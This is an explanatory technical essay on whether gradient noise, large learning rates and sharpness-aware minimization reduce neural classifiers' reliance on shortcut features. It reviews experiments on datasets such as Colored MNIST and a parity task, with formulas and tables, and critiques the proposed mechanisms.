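# How gradient noise, large learning rates and sharpness-aware minimization affect a neural network's reliance on shortcuts

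## Shortcuts, core features and the three changes to training

Training a neural network classifier on labelled examples adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels. Often several properties of the input predict the label, and the network can reach a low error by using only the easiest of them. Researchers call that property a shortcut if its link to the label holds in the training data but can break on other data. How heavily a network relies on a shortcut depends on the data and possibly also on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Researchers have credited three aspects of the optimizer with reducing this reliance: the random noise in stochastic gradients, a large learning rate, and a modified update called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

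MNIST is a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Suppose someone tints nine in ten of the training images with a colour reserved for their digit (green for 3, red for 7) and the remaining tenth with another digit's colour. Colour is now the shortcut, and shape is the core feature, meaning the harder feature that predicts the label both in training and in the test that matters. Images in their own digit's colour are aligned examples, and the rest are conflicting examples. The conflict rate, p, is the share of conflicting examples, which here is 0.1. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) includes experiments on a coloured-digit dataset with this conflict rate.

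A network that uses only colour classifies 90% of this training set correctly. On test images with colours drawn at random from the ten, its accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing. This is its balanced test accuracy, the accuracy when shortcut and label are unrelated. Worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure, the accuracy on the combination of digit and colour that the network classifies worst. It is zero for the colour-only network, which labels every red 3 as a 7, for example.

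If p is exactly zero, the colour-only network makes no training errors, so the training data never penalize it for ignoring shape. Even a few conflicting images create some pressure to use shape, so results from one case may not apply to the other.

### Simplicity bias

Networks trained with gradient methods tend to learn simple features first and sometimes use only those. This tendency is called simplicity bias, and the usual reference for its extreme form is *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The paper measures how simple a feature is by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone.

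Their synthetic data have 50 coordinates. Along one of them, a single cut at zero separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five separate bands, so telling them apart takes four cuts. Any one coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly.

To test which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced the values of some coordinates with values drawn independently of the label and left the rest unchanged. They scored how well the network still separated the classes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to about 0.5 when they randomized the one easy coordinate but stayed at 1.00 when they randomized all 49 hard ones. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide fully connected network on data with one easy coordinate and 249 hard ones.

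They also built an image version by stacking an MNIST digit (0 or 1) on a small CIFAR-10 photograph (a car or a truck). Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph. The hard features were learnable. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, and on the synthetic data the networks reached 100% without the easy coordinate.

All of these results are at p = 0, and training stopped as soon as the training loss fell below 0.01, so the networks may not have needed any feature beyond the easy one. Another of their experiments made the easy coordinate uninformative on 10% of examples, which limited the accuracy it could support to 95%, and paired it with seven-band coordinates that each supported 100%. Small fully connected networks still scored only between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Randomizing the easy coordinate lowered their accuracy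 to about 50%, while they remained invariant to the seven-band coordinates.

Those networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, well above what they could score using the easy coordinate alone. They most likely memorized the conflicting training examples individually. A conflicting example therefore doesn't necessarily push a network towards the core feature, because a network with enough capacity can memorize the exceptions in a fixed dataset.

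This experiment also tested optimizer settings, because Shah and colleagues chose the networks by validation accuracy from a grid search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Any setting that led the network to learn the harder features would have reached 100% accuracy and been chosen. None did, though they add that this doesn't show that variants of stochastic gradient descent can never overcome the bias.

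They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of k units, on d-dimensional data with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and d − 2 coordinates of pure noise. After a constant number of steps, each hidden unit has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear coordinate. Its weight on the three-band coordinate has barely changed from its random starting value and is smaller by a factor of roughly √d. Together, the units then produce an output near 1 from the linear coordinate alone, and the hinge loss used in the proof stops producing a gradient at 1. The theorem assumes batches that contain a fixed fraction of the dataset, so it describes training with little gradient noise.

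### The update rules

Gradient descent computes how the training loss L, a measure of error averaged over all training examples, changes with each weight. It then moves the weights w a short way downhill:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size. Doubling it doubles the length of the move for the same gradient.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full training set with a small random batch of B examples, drawn afresh for each step:

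$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \hat L(w), \qquad \hat L(w) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell\big(f(w;x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example, f is the network's output, and B is the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each batch gradient. Gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient.

SAM changes the place where the optimizer computes the gradient. As Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, describe it, each update first climbs and then descends:

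$$\tilde w = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla \hat L(w)}{\|\nabla \hat L(w)\|}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \hat L(\tilde w)$$

The radius ρ sets how far SAM moves the weights uphill before computing the gradient. SAM then applies that gradient to the original weights, so ρ = 0 gives SGD, and any other value requires an extra gradient computation per step. SAM was designed to find weights with low sharpness, where small changes to the weights do not raise the training loss steeply. Springer and colleagues point to conflicting evidence on whether low sharpness predicts good performance on new data. Their own account of SAM concerns how evenly a network learns easy and hard features.

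The learning rate and the gradient noise are hard to separate because each SGD update multiplies the gradient, including its noise, by the learning rate η. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² around their mean, the average of B independent draws has variance σ²/B. Each step therefore shifts the weights by a random amount of typical size ησ/√B, which grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

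Larger steps also mean fewer of them for the same progress, and this only partly offsets the effect. To cover a fixed amount of training T, counted as learning rate times number of steps, SGD takes T/η steps. If σ stays roughly constant and the errors are independent, their variances add up to

$$\frac{T}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B} = \frac{T\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

Doubling the learning rate η at a fixed batch size doubles the accumulated variance from gradient noise. If an experiment finds less reliance on the shortcut at a higher learning rate, either the learning rate itself or the added noise could be the cause, unless the experiment also enlarges the batch or computes each gradient on the full training set.

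A large η affects training even without gradient noise. Near a minimum with curvature h, one step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, the distance grows with every step and the weights can't settle there. A large η therefore rules out the sharpest minima. SAM is also meant to avoid sharp minima, but its mechanism is quite different.

When conflicting examples are rare, the noise also makes the correction for relying on colour uneven across batches. At p = 0.01 and B = 64, about 53% of batches contain no conflicting example (0.99 to the power 64). Once a network relies on colour, most of its steps do not correct this reliance, and an occasional batch corrects it strongly. The average correction is the same as under full-batch training, so any benefit of noise has to come from the unevenness. At p = 0 there are no such corrections, so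 noise cannot help in this way.

### Encoding and reliance

A network can represent a feature without using it. Encoding is how well one can read a feature from the network's internal representation, and reliance is how much the predictions change when the shortcut changes while the core feature stays the same.

The usual measure of encoding is probing error. Springer and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict one feature from the representation just before the output layer, using data in which every combination of feature values is equally common. The probing error is the classifier's error on held-out data of the same kind. Shah and colleagues randomized a feature, which measures the network's reliance on it rather than its encoding.

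Retraining only the output layer can remove almost all of a network's reliance on a shortcut, even though the representation below that layer is unchanged and still contains the shortcut. In one synthetic task of Qiu and colleagues, the average output-layer weight was 1.53 on neurons that had specialized in the core feature and 0.97 on neurons that had specialized in the shortcut. The researchers then froze everything below the output layer and retrained that layer on data where the shortcut and the label were unrelated. The averages fell to 0.57 for the core-feature neurons and 0.01 for the shortcut neurons.

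An optimizer could therefore lower the probing error for digit shape without making the network less dependent on colour. This helps anyone who plans to refit the output layer on balanced data, but may not help anyone who deploys the network unchanged.

### Unlearning and avoidance

A network can end training with lower reliance on a shortcut in two ways. Unlearning means that reliance rises and later falls within one run. Avoidance means that it stays lower from the start than under a comparison optimizer. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of test images on which the predicted digit changes when only the colour changes.

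| Share of training completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A (comparison optimizer) | 45 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Run B (unlearning) | 45 | 70 | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Run C (avoidance) | 10 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Runs B and C finish at the same value. If they recognize shapes equally well, their balanced test accuracy can also be identical, and a paper that gives only final scores would show the same improvement over run A for both. Only measurements taken during training can distinguish them. The difference matters in practice because stopping halfway would lose run B's improvement without harming run C, and an optimizer that works by avoiding the shortcut may not help a network that already relies on it.

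Comparing runs at the same step can also be misleading. A run with a tiny learning rate relies little on the shortcut at step 1,000 because it has hardly learned anything. Comparing runs at the same training loss, or at the same product of learning rate and step count, removes most of this bias.

Even a curve that falls like run B's can reflect a stronger core feature rather than a weaker shortcut. Suppose a network's output in a two-class task is the sum of a core contribution, with strength γ_c, and a shortcut contribution, with strength γ_s. If γ_s stays at 2 while γ_c grows from 1 to 6, the shortcut's share of the total drops from 67% to 25%. On conflicting examples, where the two contributions oppose each other, the net score for the right answer rises from −1 to +4, and accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. Switching the shortcut flips every prediction at first and none afterward. But switching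 it still shifts the output by 4, and the shortcut would again decide the answer in a blurred image where the core contribution is weak. To show that the shortcut itself has weakened, an experiment has to track its absolute contribution.

### What ordinary training does with a shortcut

To judge whether noise, large steps or SAM weaken a shortcut, one needs to know what happens under ordinary training. Qiu and colleagues studied this on strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature depends on one set of positions, the shortcut depends on another, and the remaining positions are irrelevant. In their parity task, each function is the product of the values at its positions, for example ten positions for the core feature and four for the shortcut. Products of more values are much harder to learn. In their staircase task, each function builds up from easy terms to hard ones. They trained a two-layer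 network with 100 hidden neurons by SGD, using 64 fresh examples in each batch.

On the parity task, the network learned the shortcut first and the core feature later, but it eventually fit the core feature perfectly, even at p = 0.01. (Qiu and colleagues state the aligned share λ, so p here is 1 − λ.) The delay hardly depended on the conflict rate when p was above about 0.2, but grew sharply below that. This result depends on training with fresh examples. With a fixed training set, many parity runs ended with the core feature poorly learned, which fits the memorization suspected above.

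Whether the shortcut later weakened depended on the conflict rate. At p near 0.4, both its encoding and the weights behind it declined as the network learned the core feature. At low p, they stayed high through extended training, and regularization did not remove them. The neurons that had specialized in the shortcut mostly continued to encode it, while other neurons learned the core feature.

Some algebra from the same paper explains both the delay and the persistence. A network that knows only the shortcut does best, under the logistic loss, with a shortcut strength of log((1 − p)/p). At that strength it already fits the aligned examples fairly well, and the gradient towards the core feature shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of what it would be if shortcut and label were unrelated. Once the network has both features, with strengths γ_c and γ_s as above, its loss is

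$$-(1-p)\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s) \;-\; p\,\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s), \qquad \phi(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For any fixed γ_c some value of γ_s minimizes this, and that value shrinks as γ_c grows. Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero. That appears to be a slip. Setting the derivative with respect to γ_s to zero gives

$$\frac{1-p}{1+e^{\gamma_c+\gamma_s}} = \frac{p}{1+e^{\gamma_c-\gamma_s}}$$

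and when γ_c is large the 1s in the denominators become negligible. What remains is $e^{2\gamma_s} = (1-p)/p$, so γ_s tends to half of log((1 − p)/p), exactly half its starting value. The correction strengthens their conclusion that shortcuts persist. The formulas give these values:

| Conflict rate p | Best shortcut strength before the core feature is learned | Limit as the core feature grows | Gradient towards the core feature, relative to no shortcut |
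|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 0.004 |

In this idealized model, ordinary training already makes shortcut strength rise and then partly fall. If shortcut strength peaks and then drops by a third under a given optimizer, the loss function alone is enough to explain that pattern.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) gives a proof that covers the early part of this account without assuming that the network splits in two. The inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the XOR function), and the third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label except on a share p of examples. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer network on fresh batches with the logistic loss.

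Their theorem requires p to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows, a learning rate well below 1/log³ d, and batches larger than d log⁶ d. After about log(d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on aligned examples and to 0 on conflicting examples as d grows. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that a network learns XOR in that many steps when there is no shortcut, so the shortcut prevents that here. The theorem doesn't cover later training, so it is consistent with the finding that networks at p = 0.01 eventually learn XOR.

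The mechanism comes down to how the shortcut weight $w_s$ changes from step to step:

$$w_s^{(t+1)} - w_s^{(t)} \approx \eta\, w_s^{(t)}\big(1-p-\phi(\bar\gamma^{(t)})\big)$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average strength of the shortcut's contribution. At first the bracket is close to one half and the weight grows exponentially. Growth stops when φ($\bar\gamma$) reaches 1 − p, which again means a strength of log((1 − p)/p). If p vanishes, that stopping point recedes as d grows, so the shortcut keeps strengthening for the whole period that the theorem covers and holds back the XOR feature exponentially.

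LaBonte and Muthukumar study a constant conflict rate with simulations and a simplified analysis. In simulations with d = 100 and a sufficiently high p, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, though not to zero. Several neurons learned XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both aligned and conflicting examples correctly. Their simplified equations for a single neuron agree with the simulations. The shortcut weight stops changing under the same condition as in the formula above, with the same lower limit of half the original strength.

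The equations also give the time when the core feature overtakes the shortcut, measured as learning rate times number of steps. If the core weight starts at 0.01, this time is about 13 for p = 0.1 and about 59 for p = 0.01, and it grows without bound as p goes to zero. Because the equations describe the limit of tiny, noiseless steps, a larger η in them only reduces the number of steps needed to reach that time. The theorem uses a small learning rate and huge batches, which is close to the same limit, so both results describe how a shortcut behaves when noise and step size have almost no effect.

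## Learning-rate sweeps on datasets with a planted shortcut

The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar describes training with very small steps. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied large steps in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. They trained the same networks repeatedly on data with a planted shortcut, raising the learning rate η from run to run, and compared the final balanced test accuracy. Larger learning rates gave higher accuracy across their datasets and networks, in one case by more than 50 points. The gain is hard to dispute, but its cause is much less clear.

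### The experiments

Four of the datasets have ten classes and combine two image features. Colored MNIST has tinted digits, and colour is again the shortcut. Double MNIST places two digits side by side; the left one gives the label, and the brighter right one is the shortcut. Both datasets have a conflict rate p of 0.025, so about 1,500 of the 60,000 training images in each are conflicting. MNIST-CIFAR extends the digit-and-photograph images of Shah and colleagues to ten classes, with the photographed object as the core feature and the digit as the shortcut. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is the type of corruption in the photograph. These two datasets have p = 0.1 for most networks. Fully connected networks did so poorly on them that Barsbey and colleagues doubled those networks' width and raised p to 0.25.

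They also used two synthetic tasks, each with two classes and p = 0.1. One is the parity task of Qiu and colleagues. In the other, moon-star, the network has to tell moons from stars, and the shortcut is the image quadrant where the shape appears.

Most runs used plain SGD with batches of 100, a constant η and no penalty on the weights, and stopped when training accuracy reached 100%. Every network therefore classified all its conflicting training examples correctly, either by using the core feature or by memorizing them. Results are generally averages over at least three random seeds. Each sweep went up to the η at which training diverged or any seed lost more than 25% in test accuracy. The sweeps therefore provide no evidence in favour of larger values, and finding the upper limit required measuring accuracy on the test set.

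| Dataset | p | Network | Range of η | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.025 | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.025 | Convolutional | 0.01–0.35 | 88.2 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.025 | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.025 | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.025 | Wide ResNet101-2 | 0.001–0.25 | 61.6 | 85.3 |
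| Double MNIST | 0.025 | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Double MNIST | 0.025 | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.1 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| Double MNIST | 0.025 | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.25 | Fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.1 | Convolutional | 0.001–0.2 | 24.5 | 41.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.1 | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0.1 | ResNet50 | 0.005–0.1 | 23.3 | 34.4 |
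| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
| Parity | 0.1 | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| Moon-star | 0.1 | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| CelebA (worst group) | not set | Swin Transformer | 10⁻⁷–10⁻⁴ | 40.9 | 48.2 |

The lowest and highest accuracies don't necessarily come from the smallest and largest learning rates in the sweep, although Barsbey and colleagues describe accuracy as rising with the learning rate.

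Even the worst networks on Colored MNIST scored far above the 10% expected from a network that used only colour, so they made considerable use of shape. Assuming ResNet18 classified every aligned test image correctly, its accuracy on the conflicting ones rose from about 65% to about 91%. On the parity task, where guessing gives 50%, the network trained with the worst setting learned almost nothing that transferred, while the one trained with the best setting reached 85.7%.

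Fully connected networks gained little on the image data. They gained 0.1 points on MNIST-CIFAR, but this was a weak test because η varied only tenfold and a quarter of the training images were conflicting. On Colored MNIST, η varied 500-fold at the same p as for the other networks, and the gain was still only 3.4 points. This fits the grid search of Shah and colleagues, in which no learning rate made their small fully connected networks use the harder features.

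Barsbey and colleagues point out that on Colored MNIST the gap between a network's worst and best scores across learning rates grows from about 4 points for the fully connected network to 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50. They conclude that the learning rate matters more as networks become more expressive. But the larger networks mostly have lower worst scores. The convolutional network's worst score was higher than ResNet50's best, and the gap for Wide ResNet101-2, which is larger than ResNet50, was only 24 points. Choosing another architecture could improve balanced accuracy on this dataset as much as tuning the learning rate.

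The CelebA experiment started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight, with batches of 16. Even the highest worst-group accuracy was below the 50% expected from random guessing. Barsbey and colleagues also describe gender as the label and hair colour as the shortcut, the reverse of the usual setup, so their percentages aren't comparable with most CelebA results.

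They also found higher accuracy at larger η on ordinary CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and estimated that these networks gave less weight to image backgrounds. They suggest that large learning rates help on standard benchmarks partly because they contain hidden shortcuts. Nobody planted those shortcuts or knows their conflict rates, so this evidence is less conclusive than the sweeps above.

### Other settings that help about as much

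The same paper compares η with other training settings, varying one at a time for ResNet18. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update. L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well, and a parameter sets how much less. Adaptive SAM adjusts SAM's uphill move to the size of the weights.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST (%) | Double MNIST (%) | MNIST-CIFAR (%) |
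|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 88.1–96.4 | 24.3–47.5 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 85.4–96.6 | 26.0–46.2 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 85.6–95.7 | 25.9–46.4 |
| Adaptive SAM radius | 68.7–91.0 | 85.7–95.8 | 26.3–34.1 |
| Focal loss parameter | 68.2–91.8 | 85.0–95.9 | 25.9–40.4 |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3 | 87.6–95.9 | 24.7–46.1 |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7 | 86.8–97.1 | 24.2–47.1 |
| L2 penalty at a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3 | 96.7–97.8 | 46.9–48.3 |

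When each setting was varied alone, the learning rate reached the highest maximum on Colored MNIST and MNIST-CIFAR, by 0.4 points on each. On Double MNIST, batch size and the L2 penalty both did better. These ranges come from separate sweeps rather than matched trials, and the table doesn't report the spread between seeds, so differences of a point or two can't support a ranking. Adaptive SAM was 13 points behind the learning rate on MNIST-CIFAR, a gap too large to dismiss for these reasons.

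The sweeps don't seem to share a baseline either. On Colored MNIST, the lowest accuracy is about 72% in the sweeps of the learning rate and the two penalties, and about 68% in all the others. The other two datasets show the same split. The Double MNIST figures may also come from single runs. In the original table, all sixteen are multiples of 0.01 percentage points, as one run on 10,000 test images would produce, whereas the figures for the other two datasets fit averages of three runs.

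The table lists batch sizes from 0.01 to 0.3333, which can't be numbers of images. They are probably reciprocals, so the batches shrink from 100 images to 3. The lowest accuracies support this because they nearly match the lowest accuracies in the momentum sweep, as they should if both sweeps began at the paper's standard batch size of 100.

On that reading, the comparison makes it harder to attribute the gain to the learning rate itself. Reducing the batch size from 100 images to 3 multiplies the accumulated noise variance Tησ²/B by about 33 for the same amount of training, without changing η. Accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR rose by 20 points in that sweep and by 23 in the learning-rate sweep. Momentum is also not fully independent of the learning rate, because the usual form with coefficient β multiplies the long-run effect of each gradient by 1/(1 − β). A coefficient of 0.99 therefore acts roughly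 like a learning rate 100 times larger.

*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* attributes the reduction in shortcut learning to SGD's implicit regularization, which gets stronger with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Full-batch gradient descent didn't give the same benefit in the paper's experiments. If that holds generally, a large learning rate is not enough without gradient noise.

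### How confident mistakes might weaken a shortcut

Barsbey and colleagues propose that the learning rate affects shortcut reliance through the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. At any learning rate, the network learns the shortcut first, so it classifies aligned examples correctly and conflicting ones incorrectly. A large learning rate then makes the weights and logits grow quickly, and the network becomes very confident, even on the conflicting examples it gets wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the conflicting examples come to dominate the loss and the gradient. Barsbey and colleagues call this an implicit reweighting of the dataset in favour of the conflicting examples.

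Their first proposition states the effect for two classes. Let the network predict by the shortcut, and multiply all its logits by a factor k. An aligned example whose correct logit leads by α has loss log(1 + e^(−kα)), which is close to e^(−kα) for large k. A conflicting example whose correct logit trails by β has loss log(1 + e^(kβ)), which is close to kβ. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{loss on conflicting examples}}{\text{loss on aligned examples}} \;\propto\; k\,e^{\alpha k}$$

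An example's push is the size of its loss gradient with respect to the difference between the two logits. If every lead and every deficit equals 1, the push is 1/(1 + e^k) for an aligned example and 1/(1 + e^(−k)) for a conflicting one. The next table gives the totals for 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples at three values of k.

| Logit scale k | Loss, aligned | Loss, conflicting | Conflicting share of loss | Push, aligned | Push, conflicting |
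|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8 | 6.6 | 18% | 25.5 | 3.7 |
| 2.94 | 4.9 | 15.0 | 75% | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 25.0 | 98% | 0.6 | 5.0 |

Scaling the logits by 5 therefore raises the conflicting examples' share of the loss from about 18% to about 98%. Their share of the total gradient magnitude with respect to the logits rises less, from about 13% to 89%, mostly because the aligned examples' gradients shrink to nearly zero. The conflicting examples' gradients grow little, since each one's magnitude cannot exceed 1.

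The two groups balance in the middle row. The shortcut's strength there is log(0.95/0.05), which the formula of Qiu and colleagues gives as the best strength for a network that uses only the shortcut. Training with tiny steps approaches this strength from below and stops there, so the conflicting examples never supply more than half of the push. A large step can overshoot it. At k = 5 the net push on the shortcut is downward, whereas at k = 1 it was strongly upward.

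Overshooting alone doesn't remove the shortcut, because the gradient only returns the shortcut's strength to 2.94. For a lasting reduction, the core feature must grow or the overshoot must do damage that training doesn't repair. Overconfidence doesn't obviously help the core feature. Aligned and conflicting examples both push towards it, but their combined push falls from 29.2 at k = 1 to 5.6 at k = 5. In a deep network, the larger weights that produce the larger logits also enlarge the gradients. If the gradients grow in proportion to k, as in the derivation by Barsbey and colleagues, their growth roughly offsets this fall in the example. The push towards the core feature then stays about the same, while the push on the shortcut reverses.

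According to a second proposition, the reversal acts mainly on the part of the network that computes the shortcut. The network's output is split into a core part, a shortcut part and a remainder, and the proposition is that the shortcut part's gradient exceeds the core part's by a factor of order e^(αk). But it assumes that the core part has already settled, meaning that its preference for the right class over the shortcut's class has zero gradient. This assumption leaves the core part with almost no gradient on conflicting examples, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, in which the network still predicts from the shortcut and has not yet learned to rely on the core feature.

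Fast logit growth also can't by itself explain why large and small η have different effects, since logits grow under small η as well. Larger logits keep reducing the cross-entropy loss even after the network classifies all its training examples correctly. The explanation therefore requires the logits to grow before the network memorizes the conflicting examples under large η, but after it memorizes them under small η.

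Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can end in memorization. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed perturbation to the inputs of fully trained networks. Predictions flipped far more often on examples that contradicted the shortcut than on those that agreed with it. Kumar concludes that networks classify the agreeing examples by a shared rule and fit the rest one by one. Kumar also used the flips to find the conflicting images in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. Rebalancing the training data with these images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. These results support the memorization half of the explanation but don't show that a larger η prevents memorization.

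For the other half, Barsbey and colleagues recorded the largest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training. Across learning rates, this share correlated very strongly with final balanced accuracy. But many other things also increase with η, including gradient noise, which would itself raise the maximum of a noisy quantity. In the table above, the conflicting examples already supply 75% of the loss at the best shortcut strength, so a high loss share doesn't require overshoot.

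Their focal-loss runs are a partial test, because focal loss shifts weight towards examples that the network gets wrong. If this reweighting were all that mattered, focal loss should match a large learning rate. It nearly did on Colored MNIST (91.8% against 92.2% for the large learning rate) and Double MNIST (95.9% against 96.4%), but on MNIST-CIFAR it reached only 40.4% against 47.5%. A better test would keep η large and cap the loss on conflicting examples. The explanation would be wrong if the benefit remained with the cap in place.

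The mechanism cannot work at p = 0. Without examples that conflict with the shortcut, the network makes no confident mistakes, and faster logit growth only strengthens the shortcut sooner. Every planted dataset in these sweeps had a conflict rate of at least 0.025.

### Evidence that networks unlearn the shortcut

Final accuracies can't distinguish unlearning from avoidance, but Barsbey and colleagues also took measurements during training. They estimated how much each input pixel contributed to a prediction with integrated gradients, a method that moves from a blank or neutral input x′ to the real input x and adds up the output's sensitivity to the pixel along the way:

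$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

On Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues compared η = 0.001 with η = 0.1. Attributions showed the networks focusing on the shortcut early in training and, under the larger η, moving away from it later. This is the pattern expected if the networks unlearned the shortcut. But the paper normalizes the attributions to compare features, so the shortcut's share can fall simply because the core feature's contribution has grown. They also note that colour and shape occupy the same pixels in this dataset, which makes attribution a poor way to separate them. Double MNIST would be better for tracking the change over time because its two digits occupy separate pixels.

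Barsbey and colleagues also examined the filters in the last convolutional layer of two ResNet18 networks trained on Colored MNIST, again with η = 0.001 and η = 0.1. They scored how selectively each filter responded to one digit class and to one colour, and labelled it as favouring shape or colour by the higher score. With η = 0.1, nearly all filters that favoured shape after about ten training steps still did at the end of training, while many that had favoured colour no longer did.

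The final share of shape-dominated filters was 55.4% in one network and 85.9% in the other, presumably the one with the larger η. If 86% of all filters end up favouring shape, most filters that start out favouring colour would switch even if their starting preference made no difference. Barsbey and colleagues say that the final shares are not enough to explain the pattern, and nearly all the filters that started out favouring shape kept that preference, which is more than 86%. But the label only compares two scores, so a filter can switch from colour to shape by becoming more selective for shape while responding to colour as strongly as before.

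These results differ from those of Qiu and colleagues, whose shortcut neurons mostly remained shortcut neurons. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge the difference. In their second proposition, they treat the core part of the network as stable and the shortcut part as changeable, whereas Qiu and colleagues assumed the reverse. A larger learning rate could explain the different results, but the tasks and networks also differ, and neither group repeated the other's experiment.

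The most direct evidence comes from tracking single neurons in a fully connected network trained on Colored MNIST with η = 0.1. A neuron's use of colour builds up over several steps, and then one large update sharply reduces it. Barsbey and colleagues call this a reset and suppose that conflicting examples cause it, but they did not trace the update to particular examples. The drop looks like real unlearning within the neuron. Its importance for the whole network is uncertain, because fully connected networks gained only 3.4 points across the sweep on this dataset.

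Small batches would make such resets stronger, because one conflicting image makes up a third of a batch of three but only a hundredth of a batch of 100. This could explain why reducing the batch size helped almost as much as raising η. If so, the confident-mistake explanation would be partly about how gradient noise helps.

### Opposing signals

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) had earlier found a similar process without any planted shortcut, in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by full-batch gradient descent and tracked the loss on each training image. The images whose loss changed most from one step to the next fell into paired groups, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. A step towards "sky means plane" lowers the loss on the first group and raises it on the second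 by a similar amount. They call features like the blue sky opposing signals. The red 7s and red 3s in a coloured-digit dataset are such a pair, with colour as the signal.

In their account, the network quickly learns to use the sky because it is a large, easy feature that helps predict whether an image shows a plane. Further training amplifies the network's internal features, including this one, so a small change in the weights has a growing effect on every image with sky. The curvature of the loss in that direction rises until it exceeds 2/η and the steps begin to overshoot. After one step the network favours "plane" for all sky images, and after the next it favours the other classes. Each overshoot raises the loss on the sky images whose class it disfavours. Their gradient grows while that of the favoured images shrinks, and the imbalance pushes the network to use sky less.

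To track the feature directly, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed the network a plain sky-coloured image and recorded the norm of its internal representation. The norm grew rapidly at first, then slowly declined once the class probabilities began to oscillate. They repeated the test on VGG-11 with batch normalization, training it once with an ordinary learning rate and once with a very small one. The two runs looked alike until oscillation began. After that, the norm declined with the ordinary learning rate but kept growing with the very small one.

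This comparison is better evidence of unlearning than anything in the sweeps. It contrasts two learning rates and tracks an absolute quantity, so a growing core feature can't explain the decline. The training used no random batches, so gradient noise can't explain it either. Rosenfeld and Risteski think it is more accurate to say that networks "unlearn simple functions" than that they learn functions of increasing complexity. However, the norm of a representation measures how strongly the network encodes a feature more than how much it relies on it. They didn't test the network on images in which sky and label were unrelated, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

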